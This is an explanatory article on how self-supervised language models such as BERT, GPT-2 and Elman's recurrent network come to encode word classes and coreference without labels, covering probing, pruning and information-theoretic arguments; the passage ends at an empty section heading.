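# Linguistic abilities that language models acquire without being taught them: word classes, coreference and the "by-catch" of word prediction

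## What does it mean to call a linguistic ability "by-catch" of training?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words based on the other words in a text. Developers train it on a great deal of text, adjusting it to improve its predictions. Nobody tells the model what a noun is or whom a pronoun stands for, yet trained models distinguish nouns from verbs and connect many pronouns with the right person or thing. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "by-catch" for capacities that a model picks up in this way. The word comes from fishing, where it means animals caught in a net set for something else.

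In the sentence "When Mary saw that the watch had stopped, she took it to a shop", the words "saw", "watch" and "shop" could each be a noun or a verb. Anyone who reads English takes "saw" as a verb and the other two as nouns, and takes "she" to be Mary and "it" to be the watch, usually without noticing. Linguists call categories such as noun and verb word classes, or parts of speech. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as "Mary" and "she". "Mary" is the antecedent of "she", the earlier expression that the pronoun refers back to.

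A dictionary is not enough for either task. "Watch" can be a noun, but it is a verb in "watch the road". If the sentence instead ends "she took it as a bad omen", "it" refers to the fact that the watch had stopped rather than to the watch, even though every word before the pronoun is the same.

### Teaching grammar with labels

Engineers who wanted a computer to do these things used to supply the answers themselves. For English word classes, the best-known source of answers is the Penn Treebank, which Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz described in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (1993). It holds over 4.5 million words of American English, each with one of 36 word-class tags (another 12 cover punctuation and currency signs). The tags are more detailed than the word classes of school grammar. For example, singular and plural nouns have separate tags, and verbs have six, depending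 on their form. Over half of the corpus also has a simple analysis of sentence structure in the form of a tree, which is why it is called a "treebank".

Making the labels was slow. A program tagged the text first and people then corrected it. In the phrase "buck up nervous newcomers", the program had tagged "up" as a preposition and an annotator changed it to a particle. In an early trial with four annotators, all with graduate training in linguistics, correcting took 20 minutes per 1,000 words and tagging from scratch took 44. At the faster speed, a single pass through 4.5 million words would take 1,500 hours. The annotators disagreed on 4.1% of words when they corrected and on 7.2% when they tagged from scratch, and the guidelines let them give a word two tags when they could not settle on one. Scoring a model against such labels therefore means comparing it with human decisions, some of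 which were uncertain.

The corresponding resource for coreference is OntoNotes. *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (Weischedel, Pradhan and colleagues, 2012) gives the example "She had a good suggestion and it was unanimously accepted", in which annotators link "it" to "a good suggestion". They also link events, such as "grew" and "the strong growth" in "Sales of passenger cars grew 22%. The strong growth followed year-to-year increases". By convention, they don't link "New York" to "a large city" in "New York is a large city", because the verb "is" already connects them, and they never link across documents. The project's stated purpose was to let developers train systems on the corpus to produce the same structure in new documents.

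OntoNotes was then used in a contest, which Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues (2012) described in *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task*, and its test set became a common benchmark. A year later, in *Towards Robust Linguistic Analysis Using OntoNotes*, Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues (2013) trained publicly available systems on the labels and ran them on that test set. The word-class tags were right for 97.1% of English words. The coreference system scored 59.7 out of 100 on the contest's official measure, an average of three scores for how well the system's groups of linked expressions match the annotators' groups. It scored 68.2 when the researchers told it in advance which expressions to link. These results are only a rough guide to how much harder coreference was than tagging, because the scales differ and the researchers suspected a bug in the coreference scorer.

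According to *Anatomy of OntoGUM* (2021), coreference systems before deep learning used either statistics or hand-written rules, and the winner of the 2011 contest consisted entirely of rules. In both kinds of system, people supplied the notion of coreference, through labels in the statistical systems and through rules in the others.

### Training on the text itself

Self-supervised training needs neither. The text supplies the right answers, because each answer is a word that somebody wrote. This kind of training has two main versions.

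In masked-word prediction, the model gets a passage with some words hidden and has to fill them in from the words on both sides, as in "When Mary saw that the watch had stopped, ___ took it to a shop." Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known model of this kind, BERT. They randomly selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000) for the model to predict. They replaced most of these with a blank symbol, but swapped one in ten for a random token and left one in ten unchanged, because the blank would never occur in the tasks people would later use the model for.

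The GPT models are trained on next-word prediction, in which the model is given only the preceding words, as in "When Mary saw that the watch had stopped, ___". Without the words that follow, it has less information, and several continuations are reasonable. But every word in the text can serve as a training example.

Both versions use the same measure of error, the cross-entropy loss. For $N$ words to be predicted it is

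$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid c_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the word that really stood at the position, $c_i$ is the context the model may see, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to that word. In masked-word prediction $c_i$ is the rest of the passage, with its blanks. In next-word prediction it is everything to the left. If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9, that position adds 0.11 to the sum (with natural logarithms). A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. Training consists of changing the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps that lower $L$.

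This formula contains no grammatical labels. An engineer could train a word-class tagger with the same loss, but then $w_i$ would be a tag chosen by an annotator, such as "plural noun", whereas here it is the word "she". The formula also has no term for whether the model has connected "she" with Mary, so a model that got the word right for an unrelated reason would receive the same score.

Doing without annotators also removes the limit on quantity. Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, more than 700 times the size of the Penn Treebank. (BERT had a second exercise as well, which was to judge whether one passage really followed another in the source or came from somewhere else at random. The answers to that also come from the text, and they contain no grammar either.)

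### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the relevant models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Readers need to understand only a few of its parts to follow the evidence.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two steps. In the attention step, the vector at each position takes in information from the vectors at other positions. In the feed-forward step, a small network transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the relevant position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so the word "she" has a different vector after each of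 the 12 layers. Researchers examine these vectors to find out what information about "she" the model has encoded by that stage.

The attention step consists of several attention heads working side by side. Each head computes three shorter vectors for every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})},$$

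where $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions, and $d_k$ is the length of these vectors. (Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that learning slows down.) The weights for each position add up to 1, and the head's output at position $i$ is the average of the values $v_j$ with these weights. Suppose that a head at "she" can choose among only three words, and that after the division "Mary" scores 2 while "watch" and "stopped" score 0. The weights are then about 0.79 for "Mary" and 0.11 for each of the others, so what moves into the vector at "she" is mostly material from "Mary".

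The feed-forward step processes each position separately, so information about Mary can reach the position of "she" only through attention. This makes attention heads an obvious place to look for coreference. In GPT models, a word can't draw on later words, because the design sets their attention scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. BERT can draw on words in both directions. In "When she arrived, Mary sat down", BERT can bring information from "Mary" into the vector at "she", while a GPT model can only bring information from "she" into the vector at "Mary".

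The smaller BERT has 144 heads, and nobody assigns them functions. Training adjusts the parameters that produce their queries and keys in whatever way lowers the loss. Vaswani and colleagues had already remarked that the heads in their translation model clearly did different things, and that many seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence. They based this on examples they had looked at and did not measure it.

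### Where the word comes from

A model that has had only self-supervised training is a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may well answer it, but it may also produce three more questions, since lists of questions occur on the web too. Most chatbots are instruction-tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further on human feedback. For example, they may have people rank several responses and then reward the model for the kind of response people preferred.

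Van Duijn and colleagues draw this distinction in the background section of a paper that compares base and instruction-tuned models with children on theory of mind, the ability to use other people's beliefs, intentions and desires to explain or anticipate what they do. Earlier language systems learned from data in which people had marked the linguistic structure. Base models get no labels, and instruction-tuned models get labels only for general features of communication, such as which of two answers is better. They argue that if these models can resolve coreference or identify word classes, the ability must therefore be an emergent property of the architecture and of training on other objectives. They call it a "legitimate empirical question" which other capacities the models "may have acquired as 'by-catch'", since researchers have observed such abilities.

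"Emergent" here describes an ability that arises without being a stated target of training. Other researchers use the word for an ability that appears abruptly once models reach a certain size, which is a separate and disputed claim.

The argument is modest and seems sound. It rebuts the quick objection that a model cannot have an ability nobody trained it to have. It gives no reason to think that a model has any particular further ability, and the paper does not claim otherwise, which is presumably why it goes on to report tests.

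The word "by-catch" doesn't specify what the training was meant to teach. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the training only as predicting masked words, although the GPT models they tested predict next words. Human ratings can also reward an ability indirectly, because people will mark down an answer that confuses Mary with her sister. If an ability shows up only after instruction tuning, it may be by-catch of the ratings rather than of word prediction. The clearest evidence about word prediction therefore comes from base models, which have not been instruction-tuned.

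### Present, used, reliable

It is also easy to run together three different claims when saying that a model "has" coreference.

- The information is present: someone who could see only the model's internal vector at "she" could work out that it refers to Mary. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read the property off the vectors.
- The model uses the information: if a researcher alters the internal state so that it points to someone else, the model's predictions change to match.
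- The model performs the task reliably: it picks the right antecedent in sentence after sentence, including sentences unlike those it met in training.

None of these guarantees the next. A vector of 768 numbers holds many kinds of information, and a probe may find some that has no effect on the model's predictions. A model may use what it has stored about Mary and still make mistakes once a second woman enters the story. A good score also doesn't show how the model reached its answers. The rule "choose the nearest name that fits the pronoun's gender" gives the right answer for "she" in the sentence about the watch, and on a test made up of such sentences, a model using only that rule would score as well as one that did something deeper.

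The difference between having linguistic knowledge and applying it affects the argument for by-catch. Van Duijn and colleagues start from the premise that models can perform tasks such as resolving coreference. For this they cite *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision* (Manning, Clark and colleagues, 2020), which explores what networks that predict masked words learn about linguistic structure. A network could have such knowledge and still perform the task badly. Likewise, finding a trace of theory of mind, or of any other capacity on the list, inside a model would not yet mean that the model can be trusted to apply it.

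## Why would predicting words reward a model for learning grammar?

The loss formula has no term for grammar, so if training produces a model that distinguishes nouns from verbs, it is most likely because the distinction helps the model predict words. How much it helps depends on what else the model can use, and a predictor with unlimited memory and text would gain nothing from it.

### Words in the same surroundings

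The American linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that linguists could describe the words of a language by their distribution, meaning all the surroundings in which each word occurs. Words of the same class share many surroundings. "Watch", "shop" and "omen" all fit into "she thought about the ___", while "arrive" and "because" do not. The British linguist J. R. Firth expressed a similar idea in 1957: "you shall know a word by the company it keeps" (quoted in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2021). Linguists call this idea the distributional hypothesis.

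Unlabelled text therefore contains evidence about word classes. The classes are also useful to a model that guesses words, because they let it reuse what it has learned. Suppose the made-up noun "blick" occurs once in the training text, in "the blick was on the table". A model with separate statistics for every word would have almost nothing to go on when "blick" turned up again. But if its vector for "blick" is similar to its vectors for other nouns, what it has learned about them applies to "blick" too: "is" may well come next, and "the" probably won't. (In 1990 Jeffrey Elman found groupings of this kind in a small network that he had trained to predict the next word.)

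Grouping words into classes can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed to predict the next word. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs, so a table of how likely each word is to follow each other word needs 100 million numbers. If each word is assigned to one of 40 classes, a table for the classes needs 1,600 numbers, plus 10,000 to record how common each word is within its class. This cruder table can't capture that "drink tea" is more likely than "drink gravel", except to the extent that "tea" is the more common word. But it is over 8,000 times smaller, and it gives sensible estimates for pairs that never occurred in the training text.

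### What a word class is worth

The reduction in loss is easiest to see in bits, which means using base-2 logarithms in the loss formula. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and it equals a loss of about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 equally likely words, of which 5,000 are nouns. With no other information, a model does best by giving each word a probability of 1 in 10,000, and its loss is $\log_2 10{,}000 = 13.29$ bits. If it can tell that the next word is a noun, it can divide the probability among 5,000 words, and its loss falls to $\log_2 5{,}000 = 12.29$ bits. Halving the number of equally likely candidates always saves one bit. If only a tenth of the vocabulary were nouns, knowing that the next word is a noun would save 3.32 bits.

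But the model has to infer the next word's class from the context, and usually it can't be certain. After "she thought about the", the next word is probably a noun, but it could be "old". If the context makes a noun 90% likely, the average loss in the example is 12.76 bits and the saving drops from 1 bit to 0.53. Even this requires the model to treat the words it has already received according to their class. For example, "watch" makes a verb more likely to come next in "the watch", but "the" or "a" more likely in "to watch".

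Words in real text are far from equally likely, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

### What an antecedent is worth

The same calculation works for coreference. In "Mary lent John her watch, and a week later ___ gave it back", suppose that a model has narrowed the missing word to "he" or "she". If it can't tell which, it gives each a probability of 0.5 and loses 1 bit. If it can work out that the missing word refers to John, because he is the one who has the watch, it can give "he" a probability of 0.9. Provided that such guesses are right nine times out of ten, the expected loss is

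$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so the saving is 0.53 bits. The proviso matters. If the model gave 0.9 to its favourite and were right only 60% of the time, it would lose 1.42 bits on average and would have done better to toss a coin. Confident guessing pays only if the model really does keep track of who is who.

Most words are unlike this one. If one word in a hundred is like it, the average saving is about 0.005 bits per word, a tiny part of a loss of several bits. But the saving is available throughout training, and over the 3.3 billion words of BERT's training text it would add up to more than 17 million bits in a single pass.

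Even a small saving affects training, because the loss is a sum over positions and each position contributes to the changes in the parameters. For artificial languages with explicit grammars, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) proved in *Unraveling Syntax* that the total loss splits into separate losses for the parts of the grammar, so progress on one part lowers the total whatever happens to the rest. But a model with too few parameters to learn every part may learn the common cases that save more and miss the rare ones that save 0.005 bits.

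The toy figure probably leaves out much of the benefit of coreference, since knowing the antecedent can also help predict the words after a referring expression. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026) give the example "Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl ..." in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*. A reader who takes "the poor girl" to be Sue can rule out many continuations that would make sense for Mary.

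Their experiments tested how much coreference helps GPT-2's surprisal, which is its loss at a single word, predict the time that people spend reading that word. This is close to, but not the same as, the value of coreference for predicting the words themselves. The researchers replaced every name or description of a repeatedly mentioned person or thing with a pronoun, so that "the tall buffalo hunter" became "he", and computed GPT-2's surprisal for the original words in this altered context. With the longest contexts, surprisal lost between 16.5% and 42.4% of its power to predict reading times, depending on the dataset and the measure of reading time. In a control condition, they replaced about as many words, but only for people and things that the text mentions once. This usually reduced surprisal's predictive power less, except in a set of very short texts.

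So GPT-2's predictions resemble those of human readers partly because the context identifies who is who. These percentages don't show how many bits GPT-2 itself lost. The closest result on loss comes from another of their comparisons, in which they gave GPT-2 either 2 tokens of context or up to 1,023. The longer context lowered surprisal for all word classes, and most for proper nouns, nouns, verbs, numerals and adjectives. This is consistent with GPT-2 keeping track of people and things, but a long context also reveals the topic and contains many words that will occur again.

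### The catch

Both toy examples are cases of one formula. Let $W$ be the next word, $G$ a grammatical feature (a word class, say, or the antecedent of a pronoun) and $R$ the information that the predictor already extracts from the context. The most that it can save by also using $G$ is

$$I(W; G \mid R) = H(W \mid R) - H(W \mid R, G).$$

Here $H(W \mid R)$ is the average loss of the best possible predictor that uses only $R$, and $H(W \mid R, G)$ is the average loss when it can also use $G$. The difference is the mutual information between the next word and the feature $G$, given $R$. In the noun example, $R$ was empty and the difference was 13.29 minus 12.29.

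This formula does not favour grammar over other kinds of information. *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) proposes measuring how many bits each word carries about later words. It treats grammatical prediction as the special case in which those bits come only from syntax and every prediction takes the same amount of memory. Topic, set phrases and repetition also carry bits about later words. If Mary is the only person in a story, a model that has only registered a woman's name can predict "she" without representing an antecedent. Learning coreference would save no bits in that story, because $R$ already contains the information needed to predict the pronoun.

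Now suppose that $R$ is the entire context, word for word. The context determines the feature, insofar as anything does, because whatever makes John the person who gives the watch back is in the preceding words. Adding $G$ to the full context therefore provides no new information, and the saving is exactly zero. The general rule, that processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else, is called the data-processing inequality.

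A predictor with unlimited memory and unlimited text would not need grammar. It could look up every previous occurrence of the same exact context and count what came next, so it would put nouns in the right places without having a category of nouns.

No real predictor can do this. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word contexts, and most long contexts occur only once in a model's training text. A model has to compress what it learns into a limited number of parameters and apply it to new sentences. The argument that prediction rewards grammar is therefore about limited predictors. For them, $R$ is an incomplete summary of the context, and grammar can improve the summary.

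Artificial languages make this easy to study, because the researcher knows the grammar behind every sentence. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style transformers to predict the last symbol of sentences from such a language. The language has eight visible symbols, and hidden symbols generate its sentences by branching into two or three others at each of three levels. Even the sentences in which every branching is threefold number more than $10^{16}$, so a model cannot memorise them all. The best possible predictor for such a language is a parsing algorithm called inside-outside. It works out which hidden symbols could have produced each stretch of the sentence, uses the rest of the sentence to rule some of them out, and predicts the missing symbol from what remains. The transformers never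 received the hidden symbols, but their loss fell in steps, and Parley used probes to connect these steps with the hidden symbols that the models had come to represent.

This shows very clearly that word prediction can reward a model for learning grammar. The case is a favourable one, though, because there is nothing to learn in Parley's language except its grammar. It has no topics, set phrases or facts about the world.

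For natural text, *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) offers an indirect test by training models on structured strings of symbols and then on text in several languages. After every kind of symbolic training, next-word loss was equal to or lower than that of models trained from scratch, so structure without real words can help. Extra English text helped far more, but it contains much besides grammar, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the larger gain came from grammar.

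Research on human readers suggests one way grammar could help a predictor with limited memory. Isono and Kajikawa (2026), in *Syntactically-guided Information Maintenance in Sentence Comprehension*, consider the fragment "The professor who supervises Alex will". The next word is likely to be a verb for something that professors do, such as "teach" or "publish". "Professor" and "will" are much more useful for guessing it than "who", "supervises" or "Alex", even though "Alex" is closer than "professor". This is because "professor" and "will" are both grammatically linked to the coming verb, while the other words' links are already complete. A reader who can't remember everything should therefore keep "professor" and "will".

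Japanese readers slowed down at points where the grammar left more words to expect and more links to complete, as one would predict if they were holding that information in memory. The evidence in English was less consistent. A transformer can draw on any earlier word within its context window, so it doesn't forget those words as a person might. But any attention a head gives to "Alex" is unavailable for "professor", and each vector has a fixed length. Choosing the right words to draw on should therefore help a transformer too, though the reading times are not evidence that it does.

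### Taking the grammar out

If grammar helps with prediction, a model should get worse at predicting when it loses grammatical information. Nikoulina and colleagues tested this idea, which they call the rediscovery hypothesis. It holds that language models that predict well do so by rediscovering regularities that linguists have already described.

The alternative they had in mind was that large networks have parameters to spare, and that the spare ones hold linguistic information which probes can find but which prediction doesn't need. So they removed parameters to see what would go. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, set the remaining ones back to their starting values and trained it again. They did this with three kinds of model:

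- RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that learns from masked-word prediction alone;
- CoVe, an older kind of network that learns by translating English into German;
- word2vec, which gives each word a single vector whatever the context.

The researchers could remove about 60% of the weights before the loss on new text became noticeably worse. For RoBERTa and CoVe, they trained probes to identify word classes, types of names (person, place and so on) and sentence structure. In most cases, probe scores fell as the loss rose. Scores for word classes fell least, while those for labelling phrases dropped steeply, which suggests that a smaller network is enough for word classes. In copies of RoBERTa saved at different points in training, scores for syntax levelled off early, while those for types of names kept improving.

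The linguistic information survived in networks that had lost half their weights and still predicted well, which counts against the idea that it sat in spare parameters. The overall correlation is weaker evidence, because heavy pruning damages a network in many ways at once, and two abilities can decline together without either depending on the other.

Among the CoVe networks with the lowest loss, however, the researchers found no significant relation between loss and probe scores. They suggest that these networks contained more linguistic information than the probes needed, so losing some of it made no difference. In another experiment, they trained CoVe with an extra penalty that pushed the angles between the vectors of neighbouring words towards random values. The resulting network had nearly the best loss but mediocre scores on a probe for sentence structure. They caution that the penalty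 applied only to the half of the network that encodes the English sentence, and that the other half may have compensated. But if the result holds up, a network can predict well with less linguistic information than training normally produces, at least of the kind this probe can detect.

The second half of the paper offers a proof. Let $W$ now stand for a whole sentence and $T$ for its labels, such as the word class of every word. Nikoulina and colleagues assume that the sentence fixes its labels and define

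$$\rho = \frac{I(T; W)}{H(W)} = \frac{H(T)}{H(W)},$$

which is the share of the sentence's information that the labels carry. If a sentence carries 100 bits and its labels 40, then $\rho$ is 0.4.

Removing all information about the labels from a vector in the model leaves a stripped vector that shares no information with them. Both the stripped vector and the labels derive from the sentence, so together they can't carry more information than it does, and the stripped vector can carry at most $(1-\rho)\,H(W)$. If the original vector carried more than this about the word to be predicted, the removal must have destroyed some of that information, and the minimum loss grows with $\rho$.

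The theorem's condition is hard to meet. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and carries 6 bits per word, 120 bits in all. With $\rho = 0.42$, about the highest value in the experiments, the stripped vector could still carry up to 70 bits. The proof then applies only if the original vector carried more than 70 bits about a single word, but identifying one of BERT's 30,000 tokens takes at most 15 bits. Even at 2 bits per word, the threshold would be 23 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that removing word classes must raise the loss for sentences of ordinary length.

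The theorem is also not specific to grammar. It would apply equally to labels that recorded only the first letter of each word, because the sentence determines those too. The authors acknowledge that the result may not seem surprising in hindsight.

The measurements are more informative. To remove a property from BERT, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read it off the vectors in the last layer, deleted the directions that the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no such classifier could beat the strategy of always naming the commonest label. Then they retrained the output layer, so that the model could adapt to what was left, and measured the loss. (Amnesic probing, an earlier method, works in a similar way but measures accuracy.)

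| Information removed | Number of labels | $\rho$ | Rise in BERT's loss | Rise in word2vec's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of names (OntoNotes) | 66 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| Word classes, coarse (Universal Dependencies) | 17 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 1.62 |
| Word classes, detailed (Universal Dependencies) | 50 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 1.79 |
| Word classes (OntoNotes) | 48 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 2.04 |

If these losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.87 means that BERT's probability for the right word fell to about 42% of its former value on average (the geometric mean). Removing the types of names left it at 88%. The two models have different losses, so the columns aren't comparable, but the order is the same in both. In a further test, the researchers repeatedly merged the two rarest word classes until a single label was left. The less information the labels contained, the less their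 removal raised BERT's loss.

A second removal method, which works against the labels during training, raised BERT's loss by 6.16 whether it removed word classes or types of names. The researchers attribute this to training ending in a bad state, so we can't use these figures to draw conclusions about grammar.

The figures in the table are hard to interpret because each round of removal deletes as many directions as there are labels, and erasing a property over many rounds also removes a good deal of other information from the vector. Deleting the same number of random directions would give a fairer baseline. The number of labels can't fully explain the figures, though, because removing the types of names did the least harm even though they had the most labels.

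The other complication is that a word largely determines its own class. A vector with no trace of the difference between nouns and verbs can't favour "watch" over "arrive", so some rise in loss was inevitable. The size of the rise still shows that BERT's predictions depend heavily on information that distinguishes word classes. It doesn't show that BERT stores this information as a category separate from what it has encoded about individual words. The method also requires one label per word, so the experiments don't test coreference.

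### By-product or instrument?

These results make "by-catch" a slightly odd word for grammar. Grammar helps a model predict words, and training presumably produces it for that reason, whereas fish netted by accident don't help a crew catch the fish it wanted.

Van Duijn and colleagues come close to this view themselves. Shortly before they introduce the word "by-catch", they write that models "improve at this task by building representations" of the rules of language. Parley's experiments fit that description well, because the best predictor of a language generated by a grammar is a parser. The rise in BERT's loss when information about word classes is removed also fits it well.

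In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) used the word "by-product" to contrast the effects of self-supervised training with imitation. In a phrase like "Mary's watch", the annotators of their test data linked "Mary" to "watch", but an attention head in BERT linked the "'s" to "watch". The head had picked up the possessive relation but marked it differently from the annotators. Clark and colleagues took such disagreements as a sign that the behaviour was a by-product of training and that BERT had not copied a human design. A by-product in this sense can be as useful for prediction as anything else in the model.

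There is a case for calling grammar a "by-product" of word prediction. Training rewards a model for grammar only as far as grammar improves its guesses, and where a simpler cue gives the same guess, the model can rely on that cue instead. Some of what probes find may also be a side effect. A vector that identifies the word "because" allows a probe to label it a conjunction, whether or not the model ever groups conjunctions together. The CoVe network with the scrambled angles still predicted well, although a probe found much less sentence structure in it than usual.

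Part of the disagreement comes from conflating what the developers intended with what the ability does in the model. Nobody at Google set out to teach BERT about nouns, so "by-catch" accurately describes their intent. The term is misleading if it suggests that the ability does nothing in the model or arose by luck.

The instrument reading seems clearly better for word classes, because they bear on almost every word and removing information about them measurably harms prediction. For coreference it is plausible but less well supported. The expected improvement in prediction per word is small, simple cues such as gender and recency can provide part of it, and the experiment on reading times measured how closely GPT-2 resembles human readers rather than how well it predicts.

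## How do researchers show that a model has learned word classes?

Language models are trained without labels such as "noun", so researchers have to look for word classes in the vectors a model computes. The oldest method is to check which words have similar vectors.

### Elman's network

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used a recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. The memory was 150 numbers, the activations of the network's "hidden units". At each word, the network computed new values for these numbers from the word and their previous values, then used them to predict the next word.

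A program generated the training text, 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate" and "cat move". The vocabulary had 29 words, and nothing marked where one sentence ended and the next began. Each word entered the network as a string of 31 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position differed from word to word. At the start, "boy" therefore had no more in common with "girl" than with "smash", so any similarity between the network's representations of "boy" and "girl" had to come from how the text used those words.

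The next word in such a text is partly random, so Elman compared the network's output with how often each word actually followed the same beginning. After six passes through the text, the average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean that the network had all the proportions right.

He then ran the text through the network again without further training and saved the 150 numbers at every word. He averaged them for each of the 29 words and applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar vectors first, then the most similar groups, until all of them form one tree. The tree had a branch of verbs and a branch of nouns. The verbs split into those that needed a direct object, those that never took one and those that could appear with or without one. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small.

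Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging alone could have produced this tree. The hidden units depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class have the same kinds of words before them, so their averages would be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. In response, Elman clustered all 27,000-plus individual vectors. He reported that the tree was the same and that no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence were mostly grouped together, as were those at the end, and the branch for "girl" had the same arrangement.

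In another test, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", in 10,000 fresh sentences and ran them through the trained network without further training. "Zog" ended up where "man" had been in the tree. The network had no chance to learn about "zog", so its position had to come from the surrounding words. This shows that context can indicate what kind of word fits, though Plate's worry about averages applies here too.

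Elman's experiment supports the claim that the network's hidden units contain information about word classes. It also gives some reason to think that the network used this information, since the output depended only on the hidden units, and similar hidden states lead to similar predictions. But a program generated the sentences from templates such as "human, verb of eating, food", so the classes were built into the text, and real speech is much less regular.

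### Speech to children

Huebner and Willits (2018), in *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, trained similar networks on transcripts of real speech by American adults to children up to the age of three. The transcripts contained about 5.3 million words, and the vocabulary was limited to the 4,096 most common. After training, a network of Elman's type with 512 hidden units had a perplexity of 43.8 on new transcripts, which means that it was on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among about 44 equally likely ones. Before training, its perplexity was about 4,100, roughly the size of the vocabulary.

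To see what the hidden units encoded, Huebner and Willits used principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction accounted for about 18% of the variation and separated nouns from other words. The second accounted for 13%, with verbs at one end and interjections and imitations of sounds at the other. The third had more to do with meaning and ran from words about eating to words about playing.

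This is stronger evidence than Elman's, because nobody designed the text around word classes. The analysis uses no grammatical labels, so it is also striking that the noun direction came first. Huebner and Willits describe this direction only as the extent to which a word tends to follow words like "the" and "my" and to come before words like "is" and "can". Zellig Harris, who thought that linguists could describe words by their distribution, would have considered that much the same thing as being a noun.

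The researchers did give the network some help, though, by splitting the endings off nouns and verbs before training and treating them as separate words, so that "jumped" became "jump" and "ed". Distinguishing verbs from nouns helps a network predict "ed" more directly than it helps it predict most words. Children hear these endings too, but they have to find them on their own.

### Reading a word class off a vector

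Clustering shows the biggest differences between vectors, and in a large model word class may not be among them. A probe tests for one particular property instead. Consider "They kept a record of the meeting" and "They record every meeting". The word "record" is a noun in the first sentence and a verb in the second, and the question is whether its two vectors differ in a way that reveals this. Researchers proceed as follows:

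1. They take a text in which annotators have tagged every word, such as the Penn Treebank.
2. They run the text through the model without changing the model's parameters, and save the vector at every word.
3. They train a classifier to predict the tags from the vectors.
4. They test the classifier on sentences that played no part in its training.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For a vector $h$, it gives tag $k$ the probability

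$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(a_k \cdot h + b_k)}{\sum_m \exp(a_m \cdot h + b_m)},$$

where $a_k$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b_k$ is a constant that lets the probe favour common tags. Training the probe means finding good values for $a_k$ and $b_k$.

Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, and that "record" had the vector (1.5, 0.2) as a noun and (−0.5, 0.2) as a verb. Suppose also that the trained probe had the weights (1, 0) for "noun" and (−1, 0) for "verb", with both constants at zero. For the noun, the two scores are 1.5 and −1.5, and the probability of "noun" is 0.95. For the verb, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, and the probability of "verb" is 0.73. The second number in each vector, which might carry the topic of the sentence, has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the result. Real probes are much larger. A probe for the smaller BERT and a set of 45 tags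 has 34,605 adjustable numbers.

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues trained linear probes on several models and reported the results for each model's best layer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context.

| Source of the vectors | Penn Treebank (% of tags right) | English web text (% of tags right) |
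|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 90.5 | 83.9 |
| OpenAI's 2018 transformer | 93.8 | 91.3 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 97.0 | 95.2 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 96.7 | 95.8 |
| ELMo | 97.3 | 95.6 |
| Best purpose-built tagger without pretraining | 98.0 | 95.8 |

ELMo, a model from early 2018, combines two recurrent networks, one that predicts each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it. OpenAI's transformer was the first GPT model.

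GloVe, the baseline, gives "record" the same vector as a noun and as a verb, so the probe has to tag both alike and gets one of them wrong. With GloVe, the probe still tagged 90.5% of the words in the Penn Treebank correctly, because most words nearly always belong to one class. The language models' contribution is to tag many of the remaining words correctly. ELMo, for example, reduced the share of wrong tags from 9.5% to 2.7%.

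OpenAI's model did worst of the three, probably partly because it can't use later words. In "I saw her watch", "watch" may be a noun or a verb, and only a continuation such as "the road" shows that it is a verb. The model was also trained on text without capital letters, and the three models differed in their training data. Liu and colleagues didn't try to separate these causes.

### Where in the model

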